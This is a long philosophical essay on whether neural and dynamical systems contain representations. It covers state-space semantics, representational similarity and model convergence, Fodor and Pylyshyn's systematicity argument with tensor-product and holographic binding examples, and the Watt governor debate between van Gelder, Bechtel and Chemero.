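Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are units, and a position on an axis is a level of activity, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as being heavy or being alive. Fodor and Lepore saw no reason why an account of similar brain states should also explain similar concepts.

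They gave the example of a person who locates rocks on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. A second person agrees on all three but also has a dimension for how animate things are, on which rocks rank above turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet it seems wrong to say the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

This example counts against Churchland's claim that one can compare concepts by fitting a smaller space inside a larger one. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell, because a person who thinks rocks are animate will presumably place them closer to turtles and further from bricks, and a comparison that includes turtles and bricks will detect this. But the comparison will not show how much two people can differ before they no longer share the concept.

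Fodor and Lepore's other, more serious complaint is that content is supposed to determine the conditions under which a thought is true, and similarity of content doesn't. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is a lot like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Likewise, a landscape with a tiger in it can be very similar to one without, but an animal's perceptual system has to tell them apart. A defender could reply that the tiger makes a large difference in the animal's state space, but would then have to explain what makes that difference about a tiger.

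### From small networks to brains and large models

Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare a computer model with a brain, since nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced a method that avoids this problem. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems and, within each system, measure how much the response patterns differ for each pair of stimuli. They then compare the two tables of differences. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is a simple case of this method.

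According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, if the noise is first made equal in all directions, the distances in the tables capture whatever a weighted sum of the activities could read out. They therefore show which distinctions are available in a convenient format. But they can mislead us about how a system draws those distinctions. If all the animals in a set of photographs are outdoors and all the tools are indoors, a system that responds to animals could produce the same table as one that responds to grass and sky. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism may explain why comparisons of primate vision with deep networks have given contradictory results.

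In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much bolder claim about trained networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026) summarise it in *The Concept of Representation in ML* as the claim that models become more alike in their internal geometry as they get larger and better, even when one is trained on images and another on text. Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens because all the models are approximating the structure of a single underlying reality. To test for such convergence, one can give an image model some photographs and a language model their captions, then check whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

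*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming" but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Others doubt that the usual scores measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models get higher scores by chance.

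The width of a model's layers can inflate some similarity scores. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two models' whole tables of similarities between inputs. For unrelated models, the expected CKA score is above zero and grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of units in a layer and n is the number of inputs. Measures based on nearest neighbours hardly have this problem. If one lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both models, unrelated models will share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them on average, however wide they are, which is one per cent for ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs.

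The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have many more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling one model's inputs, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog might be paired with the caption of a bridge. They repeated this many times, recalculating the score and redoing the search for the best layers each time, to see what chance alone produces. After the correction, the convergence found with whole-table measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between neighbours did not. They proposed instead an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours.

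Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for searching over layers can itself remove the upward trend in CKA, and that global convergence therefore remains open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as "the same". Allowing any linear transformation can nearly guarantee a match on a small sample, while requiring all distances to be equal will generally rule out a match between models of different widths.

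High scores may also have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture and inputs. This doesn't refute convergence between image and language models, which have less in common to begin with. On current evidence, it is fairly secure that models agree about neighbours, but not that their whole geometries converge.

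### Whether geometry fixes content

Landau and Keren argue that even the strongest version of the convergence claim, if true, wouldn't show what the models represent. A measure of alignment can show that two systems organise their inputs similarly, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem, since it can't distinguish accurate states from mistaken ones. They treat Gröger and colleagues' findings as a practical instance of that problem, which seems wrong. Chance similarity is a statistical problem that shuffling can correct, whereas the disjunction problem would remain with unlimited data and no noise.

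Their main conclusion is right, and the prism wearer from the first section shows why. When objects are at −10, 0 and 10 degrees, her position unit has activations of 10, 0 and −10, while another person's has activations of −10, 0 and 10. The distances between activations are 10, 10 and 20 in both cases, so Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a perfect score of 1, even though one of the two reaches the wrong way. The measure ignores reflections by design, which makes it useful for comparing networks with different units, but here the reflection is the entire error.

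The comparison also depends on pairing the vectors by stimulus, which the geometry alone doesn't provide. Laakso and Cottrell assume labelled points, meaning that the researcher already knows which stimulus produced each vector and pairs the vectors accordingly. When Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs, they leave every distance within each model unchanged, but the agreement falls to chance.

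A defender of Churchland could reply that a large enough set of points has such an irregular shape that only one pairing makes the distances match, so no labels are needed. That may be true of some models, but the pairing would only tell us which state in one network corresponds to which state in the other. If both networks learned from the same readings of coloured samples, their matching states could be about the samples, the light the samples reflect or the readings themselves.

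Shared geometry fixes how states are related but not what they are about. It can still rule out some contents. If a network gives the same vector to every trout and every salmon, that vector doesn't represent trout as opposed to salmon. And once something else has tied a few points to things in the world, the distances may largely determine what the other points represent, as a few known landmarks let a traveller use an unlabelled map.

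Churchland seems to have wanted something like this, since Fodor and Lepore report that he came to rely on causal links with the world to give the dimensions their meaning. They asked why causal links shouldn't then fix the content of every concept directly, which would make positions unnecessary. The map suggests that a few links could be enough for many points. But we still need an account of what fixes the landmarks, and causes alone won't provide one if a state can have the wrong cause. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the system in a particular task, and at the later stages that use it.

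## The symbolic objection, from 1988

The thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John involve the same two people and the same relation, so anyone who can tell the thoughts apart must keep track of who loves whom. The distance between two patterns in a state space doesn't explain how a person does this. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not do it in the way that thought requires. They accepted that networks represent things, since connectionists label units or groups of units with what they stand for. But they objected that these representations lack constituent structure, because they have no parts that are themselves representations.

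### Symbols with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A&B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other is a symbolic machine, which they called Classical, that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P.

On the tape, "A&B" physically contains "A", but in the network the node labelled "A&B" doesn't contain the node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and renaming the nodes "rain" and "Tuesday" wouldn't change how the network runs. The symbolic machine's one rule also covers "C&D" and much longer expressions of the same form, whereas the network needs a new connection for each case.

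Spreading a representation over many units doesn't solve this. A pattern across a thousand units has a thousand parts, but those parts are constituents only if they have their own contents and the content of the whole is built from them. Hinton had suggested using features that combine a person with a role, such as "John-agent" (John as the one who acts). Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if such features have no internal structure, "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" (John as the one acted on) than to "has-a-handle".

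### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's older argument was about productivity, the capacity to understand and think indefinitely many things with a finite brain. A system can do this if it has a finite stock of parts and rules that apply to their own results. Adding tape to a symbolic machine leaves its program unchanged, but adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes its connections.

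The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this capacity, because hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" and longer chains of the same kind, which are also recursive. That shows people can handle some recursion, but not that their capacity is unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn then set aside productivity for an argument that doesn't depend on unlimited capacities.

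This argument starts from systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Someone who learned English from a huge phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. We would expect this if sentences consist of words and phrases that can occupy several positions, and each word means roughly the same thing in each position. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts, too, must consist of reusable parts.

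Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They were "prepared to bet" on this but cited no experiment.

The case for people is stronger but incomplete. Adults who understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have encountered names and noun phrases as both subject and object many times. They might understand both sentences because their experience covered both patterns, not because the ability to understand one comes with the ability to understand the other. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to control what the learner has encountered, which is hard with children and easy with networks.

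In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) states the resulting challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with constituent structure), it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to the idea that neural networks implement a symbolic system. They pointed out that a VAX, a computer of the time, manipulates symbols even though it is a network of switches that pass on excitation. They thought a theory of a neural network that implemented symbols in this way would describe the mind's machinery and leave the symbolic account of thinking unchanged.

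### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, answered that activation vectors can have a different kind of structure. The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Smolensky's method first binds each person to a role by multiplying every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a matrix called a tensor product.

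Let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (−0.8, 0.6). For "John loves Mary", the matrices are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Mary as patient | (−2.4, 1.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Sum | (−1.8, 2.6) | (0.4, 2.2) |

In a network, the four numbers in the sum would be the activations of four units. None of them shows John, and neither do the rows or columns. But multiplying the matrix by the agent role gives him back:

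−1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1

0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2.

This works because the agent role multiplied by itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while the agent role multiplied by the patient role gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Mary's contribution therefore cancels out. Multiplying by the patient role returns (3, 1) in the same way. Each of these calculations is a weighted sum, so ordinary units with fixed weights can carry it out. (The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and therefore longer role vectors.)

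"Mary loves John" uses the same vectors with the people swapped, which gives the rows (1, 3) and (−1, 2). A network that can bind any person to either role can represent both thoughts, and the two representations are related in a regular way.

### Whether absent parts can do anything

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. Symbols on a tape have *concatenative* compositionality, because a complex expression physically contains its parts. A system has *functional* compositionality if it has general and reliable procedures for building complex representations from parts and for recovering those parts, whether or not the whole physically contains them. For example, one can encode the pair (3, 2) as 2³ × 3² = 72 and recover it by factorising 72. Van Gelder held that networks could have functional compositionality without implementing a symbol system.

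In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this is not enough. When a symbolic machine has "John loves Mary" on its tape, "John" is on the tape too and can affect what the machine does next. When a network is in the corresponding tensor state, the vector for John need not be active anywhere, even though the state could have been built from it. Parts that are not present can't cause anything, so they can't explain why thought is systematic.

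The example supports part of this reply. The matrix doesn't contain John, and nothing in it singles out John and Mary as its parts. Binding its two columns, (−1.8, 0.4) and (2.6, 2.2), to the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same matrix. The division into John and Mary matters only because later units have weights that match the agent and patient roles.

But who the agent is makes a specific difference to what happens downstream, even though no separate item in the network stands for him. If Bill, whose vector is (2, 0), replaces John as the agent, all four numbers change, and the rows become (−1.2, 3.4) and (−0.8, 0.6). Units that multiply by the agent role now produce (2, 0), while units that multiply by the patient role still produce (3, 1). Similarly, when a ball rolls north-east, its northward speed determines when it will hit a wall to the north, although no part of the ball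 is rolling due north.

A network can also process the structure without extracting the parts. Multiply the matrix for "John loves Mary" by another with the rows (−0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96), and the result has the rows (1, 3) and (−1, 2), which is "Mary loves John". The same weights exchange the agent and patient for any two people. A symbolic machine would normally copy the two names into new positions, but here the vectors for John and Mary, (1, 2) and (3, 1), never appear. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the processes in a symbolic system to depend on the form of its representations, and this one does. They also required a representation to contain its parts, which this one doesn't.

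Fodor and McLaughlin's argument therefore fails if it rests on the claim that only a physically separate part can explain anything. They also demanded that systematicity follow from a system's basic organisation and not from a fortunate choice of weights. Tensor products don't meet this demand, since one can build a network that binds John to the agent role but cannot bind him to the other role. But one can also program a symbolic machine with a grammar that allows "John" only as a subject. Both theories need the further assumption that the same parts can fill different positions.

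It is harder to say whether Smolensky's network merely implements a symbol system. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes Smolensky's vectors as encoding Classical trees, the branching structures that show how the parts of an expression fit together. Some philosophers go further and hold that the way symbols are physically put together is a detail of implementation, and that such a network would therefore have a language of thought. On that view the symbolic theory survives, but it no longer requires the symbol "John" to be physically present whenever someone thinks that John loves Mary. This is a considerable retreat from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 claim that the part-whole relation among symbols corresponds to a physical relation among brain states.

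### Holographic reduced representations

Tensor products grow quickly. If each person and each role is represented by 100 numbers, binding a person to a role takes 10,000 numbers, and binding a whole sentence to a role, as in "Bill believes that John loves Mary", takes 1,000,000. In 1991 Tony Plate proposed holographic reduced representations, which keep every representation the same length.

They bind two vectors by circular convolution. Number the positions in each vector from 0 to n − 1. To get entry j of the result, take every product of an entry from one vector and an entry from the other whose positions add up to j, and sum these products. Positions wrap round, so that n counts as 0. In symbols,

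cⱼ = Σₖ aₖ bⱼ₋ₖ.

For instance, let a role be (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and a filler, the thing that fills it, be (3, 0, 3). The first entry of the result is

2/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 3 + (−1/3) × 0 = 4,

and the other two are both 1. So two vectors of three numbers yield (4, 1, 1), which also has three numbers, where a tensor product would have nine. A related operation, circular correlation, recovers the filler:

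bⱼ = Σₖ aₖ cⱼ₊ₖ.

Applied to the role and (4, 1, 1), it returns (3, 0, 3).

The recovery is exact here because the role vector is specially chosen and there is only one pair. When a representation adds several bound pairs together, recovering one filler also picks up noise from the others. The system then needs to compare the noisy result with a list of known vectors and choose the closest. Longer vectors reduce the effect of the noise, but with any fixed number of units, adding more structure eventually makes the parts hard to recover.

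### BioSLIE and the card task

In *Cognition with Neurons*, Eliasmith (2005) used these representations in BioSLIE, a model built from simulated spiking neurons. He gave it a reasoning problem that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. A person sees four cards, which show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. She is given a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and has to choose the cards that could show it to be false. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number. More than 90 per cent of people get this wrong, usually by choosing the vowel and the even number, or the vowel alone. They do much better with rules about permission, such as "if someone is drinking alcohol, then that person is over 21".

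BioSLIE has ten connected groups of about 2,000 neurons each. (A later description, by Eliasmith, in *Dynamics, Control, and Cognition*, puts the total at about 17,000.) The neurons' spikes carry vectors of 100 numbers, which later neurons can recover by a weighted sum. The model represents "if a then b" as

R = relation ⊗ implies + antecedent ⊗ a + consequent ⊗ b,

where ⊗ is circular convolution. R has 100 numbers, just like each of the vectors that went into it. This is why Eliasmith denies that BioSLIE merely implements a symbol system: R doesn't explicitly contain its constituents.

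The model must learn a transformation, another vector of 100 numbers, that turns a rule into the cards to choose. During training it receives rules, the expected answers, and a signal indicating the context. Its connection weights gradually change to store a suitable transformation for each context. In one simulation, BioSLIE learned to choose cards a and b in an abstract context, and a and not-b in a permissive one. With learning turned off, changing only the context signal made it switch between the two answers.

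The model reproduces the human pattern but doesn't explain where it comes from, because Eliasmith gave it the usual wrong answer to learn in the abstract context. He hypothesizes that people apply inferences they have learned in similar situations, and the model shows that a single mechanism could do this in both contexts.

The test of systematicity used the permissive context throughout. BioSLIE learned from two rules, "if drinking alcohol, then over 21" and "if driving, then over 16". Eliasmith then switched learning off and presented a new one, "if voting, then over 18". To read the answer, he measured how similar the output was to known vectors, with 1 as the maximum. The three highest scores for each rule were:

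| Rule | Correct cards | Next highest |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking, over 21 (training) | not over 21: 0.43; drinking: 0.33 | not driving: 0.27 |
| Driving, over 16 (training) | not over 16: 0.80; driving: 0.53 | not drinking: 0.35 |
| Voting, over 18 (new) | not over 18: 0.38; voting: 0.35 | driving: 0.27 |

The two correct cards scored highest for the new rule, so BioSLIE had not just stored the training answers. But the margin was small, and the next-highest score went to a card from a training rule. Taking the two highest scores gives the right answers for all three rules. Eliasmith says that a simple threshold is enough, but no single threshold works for all three, because "not drinking" scored higher where it was wrong than "drinking" did where it was right. In the 2005 version of the test, which used letters in place of the voting rule and its training examples, the second correct answer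 scored 0.17 and the next item 0.14.

BioSLIE's success on one new rule after training on two is weak evidence of a general ability. Still, it applies one learned transformation to a new rule because of the rule's form, without first splitting the rule into symbols, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not do. But Eliasmith built in the roles and the binding operation, so the model doesn't show that a network could learn them.

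### What trained networks generalise to

Connectionists proposed several systematic networks after 1988, and the two sides disagreed about what these networks showed. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded in print that any of the networks gave a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

Part of the difficulty was that "systematic" had weaker and stronger senses. In the weaker sense, a network can handle new combinations of words, but only if each word appeared in each position during training. Strong systematicity requires it to handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argued that standard feedforward and recurrent networks can't do this if each word has its own input and output units. For example, if John is never a patient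 in training, the network never learns useful weights for the unit that stands for John in that position.

Later experiments supported this diagnosis. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks did almost perfectly on new commands when the training commands were a large random sample. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, they nearly always failed on commands such as "jump twice", although they had seen other verbs combined with "twice".

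In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results from a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on a long series of small artificial languages in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to infer each word's use from a few examples. It did about as well as people at interpreting new combinations, and it solved the "jump" problem. It still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training data, so in Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms it had become more systematic without becoming productive.

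Special training may not be necessary. In 2025 Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that standard networks can learn to handle new combinations of familiar components if they and their training sets are large enough and the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. When the networks succeeded, a weighted sum of their hidden activations could recover the components of the task, much as multiplying by the agent role recovers John, even though the networks had learned this code in training and nobody had designed it.

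Such tests are harder to run on large language models, because their training text is so large that researchers often can't tell whether a combination is new to the model. Controlled experiments with smaller networks are therefore better evidence about systematicity, even though the larger models can do far more.

These results count against the claim that a network can be systematic only if someone builds symbols into it. They also suggest that a network's systematicity depends heavily on its training, which fits the alternative explanation of why adults understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". However, Fodor and Pylyshyn cited evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage at which they allow one internal structure for subject noun phrases and another for object noun phrases. If so, children generalise across positions from the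 start, whereas Lake and Baroni's 2018 networks could finish training without generalising "jump" to a new phrase.

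## The dynamical objection, from 1991

The symbolic theorists and the connectionists disagreed about the form of internal representations, but both thought that intelligent behaviour depends on them. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that much of what animals do does not. He advised robot builders "to use the world as its own model", so that a robot would sense its surroundings again instead of consulting an internal description.

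Brooks's group at MIT built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drink cans from offices. One of its control systems drove it towards things that looked like tables, and another turned it to face things that looked like cans. Neither sent anything to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Each action put Herbert where its sensors would trigger the next, without a central program listing the actions in order.

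Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, found such robots impressive but doubted that insect-like reactions would scale up to mammalian cognition. A commenter on *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a blog discussion of Hutto and Myin's views, argued that the robots count against representation in cognition only if they have cognitive capacities and lack representations. It isn't obvious that Herbert lacks representations. Its stationary wheels normally mean that a can is within reach, and if someone held the wheels still, the arm would reach out even with no can there. Much the same question arises about a simpler machine, which became the standard example in this debate.

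### Two ways to govern a steam engine

A steam engine that drives a mill has to turn at a steady speed although the steam pressure and the load keep changing. In 1995 Tim van Gelder described two devices that could do this by adjusting the throttle valve. The first is an imaginary computational governor, which repeats these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
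3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it.
4. Adjust the valve.

This device needs something inside it that stands for the current speed, because it has to compare that speed with another. Van Gelder thought that representation, computation, a repeated sequence of steps, and a division into parts with separate subtasks normally occur together.

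The second device is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted from windmills in the eighteenth century. Gears connect the flywheel to an upright spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. As the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, the arm obeys the equation

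d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt).

Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio between the engine and the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and r is a constant for friction at the hinge. The first term represents the outward push from the spindle's rotation, the second the downward pull of gravity, and the third the friction that slows the arm's swing. A second equation gives the rate of change of ω, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ.

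When the arms are steady, dθ/dt and d²θ/dt² are both zero. If the arms are away from the spindle, dividing by sin θ gives

cos θ = g/(l(nω)²).

With arms 0.25 m long, a spindle speed of 7 radians per second gives cos θ = 9.81/(0.25 × 49) = 0.80, so the arms hang at an angle of about 37 degrees. At 8 radians per second the angle is about 52 degrees. Below about 6.3 radians per second the equation has no solution, and the arms hang straight down whatever the speed.

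### Why van Gelder denied that the arms represent speed

Van Gelder thought it was misleading, though attractive, to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed because the arms rise with it. He accepted the usual idea that a representation stands in for something. But he argued that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, and that correlation alone doesn't make one thing represent another.

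He also denied that the arm angle and the engine speed are properly correlated, because they match only when the system is in equilibrium. Suppose someone disconnects a loom and the engine suddenly speeds up, taking the spindle from 7 to 8 radians per second. For a moment the arms are still at 37 degrees. The equation then gives them an outward acceleration of about 7 radians per second per second, and they take time to reach their new position. Meanwhile the valve is already closing and the speed is changing again.

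Van Gelder's main argument was that the centrifugal governor's arm angle and the engine speed are always determining each other's behaviour. He thought this relationship too subtle for the notion of representation, which he called "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool". The computational governor first measures the speed and then acts on the result, whereas the centrifugal governor has no separate steps of measuring and acting.

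### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel argued in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. On his account, representation involves a thing represented (here, the flywheel's speed), a state that carries information about it (the angle of the arms) and a user that relies on that information (the valve).

The flywheel, the arms and the valve work on different physical principles. Steam pressure and load determine the flywheel's speed, rotation raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that could operate it. Bechtel thought engineers leave out the word "representation" because the connection between the arms and the speed is too obvious to need stating. Anyone who didn't understand the governor would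 first have to learn that the arms register the speed.

He agreed that correlation is not sufficient for representation, and doubted that it is even necessary. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains representation in terms of biological function, argued that a state can represent something it has never covaried with. An instrument designed to detect radiation leaks might produce only false alarms because there are no leaks, but those alarms would still represent leaks. On this view, arms that lag behind the engine slightly misrepresent its speed.

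The lag is also a weaker objection than it looks. The equation can be solved for the spindle's speed, so an observer who measured the arm's angle, velocity and acceleration could calculate the exact speed even during the lag. But the valve responds only to the angle. The distinction between decoding and use applies here too, because the arms' motion contains information about the speed that the valve doesn't use.

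Mutual influence doesn't rule out representation either. A driver trying to keep to 50 km/h looks at the speedometer and adjusts the pedal, which changes the speed and therefore the reading. The reading and the speed influence each other throughout, yet people still take the speedometer to represent speed. Van Gelder could reply that the driver understands the reading as a speed, whereas the valve just moves when the linkage pushes it. The argument would then be about how much a user has to do with a state before it counts as a representation, rather than about coupling.

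Bechtel's condition may be too easy to meet. The height of the linkage also varies with the speed, and the valve depends on it in the same way, so each step in the causal chain seems to represent the speed. The angle of the arms corresponds just as well to how far the valve should close. Watt's purpose in adding the arms favours "speed" as the content, but a brain has no designer. Bechtel says that natural selection can supply the function instead, but a history of selection may not determine which of such closely connected contents is represented, as the dispute about the frog's tectum shows.

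Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel reached different conclusions because they understood representation differently. This seems right, since they agree about every movement of the machine. Keijzer argued that this does not settle the matter, and that the disagreement marks a real conceptual shift between traditional cognitive science and the dynamical approach.

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) shows how easily one can describe the governor in cognitive terms. It applies active inference, a theory on which organisms act and perceive so as to reduce errors in their predictions. It treats the governor as if it had a model of the steam engine and were correcting its predictions. The paper concludes that the model belongs to an observer's description and need not exist inside the governor. If so, finding that such a description fits a brain is only weak evidence that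 the brain contains a model.

### The governor as a model of the mind

The governor matters to cognitive science only if minds resemble it. Van Gelder proposed that minds might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the idealised computer mathematicians use to define computation. Eliasmith replied that the two can't play similar roles. The Turing machine is a mathematical object, provably equivalent to other general definitions of computation, so one can say exactly which systems belong to its class. The governor is a particular physical device, and being "like" it has no exact meaning. Van Gelder also rejected the idea that brains are built out of governors the way neural networks are built out of units. Eliasmith concluded that the governor could serve only as an analogy. He added that the lessons van Gelder drew from it, such as that very different systems can perform the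 same task, were already familiar from connectionism.

He agreed with van Gelder that the governor has no representations, but thought this implied nothing about people. Van Gelder had also accepted that dynamical models could contain representations, which might be states, trajectories or attractors (states or cycles towards which a system tends to move). Eliasmith asked why, if representation is understood so broadly, the governor shouldn't count as representational too. Van Gelder's 1995 paper contains no clear answer.

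The 1998 version of the dynamical hypothesis relies less on the governor. It has two parts: that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and that dynamics is the way to understand them. Van Gelder defined a dynamical system as one whose states can be nearer to or further from each other, where these distances affect what the system does. In many of them, the amount of change also depends on how much time has passed. By contrast, a digital computer moves between discrete states according to rules, and the only aspect of time that matters is the order of the steps. The hypothesis is therefore a distinct claim about cognition, and it doesn't exclude representations. If a quantity such as the activity x in the head-turning model represents something, it can do so inside a dynamical system.

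One of van Gelder's examples was an experiment on wagging the index fingers. At low speeds people can move them either symmetrically or alternately. As they speed up, the alternating pattern breaks down and they switch to the symmetrical one. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this in 1985 with an equation for φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

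dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

When φ is 180 degrees the fingers alternate, and a small deviation from that pattern grows or shrinks at a rate of a − 4b times its size. If a and b are both 1, the rate is −3 and the deviation dies away. Faster movement corresponds to a smaller b. If b falls to 0.1, the rate is +0.6, and any small deviation grows until the fingers move together. For the symmetrical pattern the rate is −a − 4b, which is negative at every speed. The equation predicts the switch without including any internal state that stands for the fingers, but it also describes very little of what goes on in the brain.

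Finger-wagging is much simpler than reasoning, so van Gelder needed an example of higher cognition. In 1995 he used motivational oscillatory theory, a model by the psychologists James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer. Its linked equations describe motivation, consumption, preference and movement towards a single desired object, such as food, and reproduce cycles like those of hunger and eating. Van Gelder presented it as a model of choosing between options that each have attractions and drawbacks, which he said is surely high-level cognition.

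Eliasmith objected that all living things face recurrent hunger, and that a model of when to eat tells us little about difficult personal decisions. He also pointed out that Busemeyer and Townsend described their work as computational and assumed that a neural system carries out the computations. Both points are fair. He was less convincing when he replied to van Gelder, who had listed cyclic operation as a mark of computation, that this theory is about cycles. Van Gelder meant a program that returns to its first step, not an appetite that comes back every few hours. The hunger objection doesn't apply to decision field theory, a related model of human choice under uncertainty that van Gelder used in 1998. In that model, a person's preference for each action builds up as attention moves among the possible gains and losses, until one preference passes a threshold.

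*Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) recommends using the MONIAC as the example instead of the governor. The economist Bill Phillips built this machine in 1949 to model the British economy with water flowing between tanks. Like the governor, it works by continuous physical change and doesn't follow a list of instructions. But its water levels stand for quantities such as savings, which are not themselves in the machine, and someone who didn't know this would not understand what the machine is for. A system can therefore be fully dynamical and still contain many representations.

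### Whether representational descriptions add anything

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and defender of Gibson, gave the dynamical objection a more careful form in a 2000 paper and a 2009 book. He separated the claim that cognitive systems contain no representations from the claim that explanations of them don't need any. He defended the second claim but thought the first was probably false, on a reasonable definition of representation, even for systems like the governor.

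Chemero argues that once the equations predict what a system does, and what it would do in other circumstances, calling one of its variables a representation adds nothing. *Chemero 2009 chapter 4 dynamical stance* (2011), a blog commentary on his book, compares this to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a creature's behaviour from its beliefs and desires without worrying about the mechanism. Someone who takes Chemero's "dynamical stance" is likewise satisfied with a complete dynamical model.

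One can test this on the governor by looking for a prediction that depends on the representational description. Suppose someone holds the arms at 52 degrees while the spindle turns at 7 radians per second. On Bechtel's account, the valve will behave as if the engine were running too fast, and the engine will slow down. But the equations predict the same result if θ is fixed at 52 degrees, and they also give the amount by which the engine slows, so Chemero is right in this case.

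Suppose that a belt drives the spindle and starts to slip, so that n falls from 1 to 0.9. The arms will settle at 37 degrees when the engine turns at about 7.8 radians per second instead of 7. The equations predict this too. The representational description adds that the arms misrepresent the speed, which the equations can't express because both values of n are equally consistent with physics. Knowing this matters to a mechanic deciding what to repair, but it doesn't improve the explanation of why the engine runs fast.

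The representational description may be more useful across different machines. If someone replaces the governor's arms with an electric speed sensor and a motor, the equation for the arms no longer applies, yet the new governor works for a similar reason, since one part registers the speed and another uses it to set the valve. Chemero could reply that a more general equation, with the valve's position as some function of past speeds, covers both devices, but that equation leaves out the intermediate state, which an engineer needs to know where to intervene.

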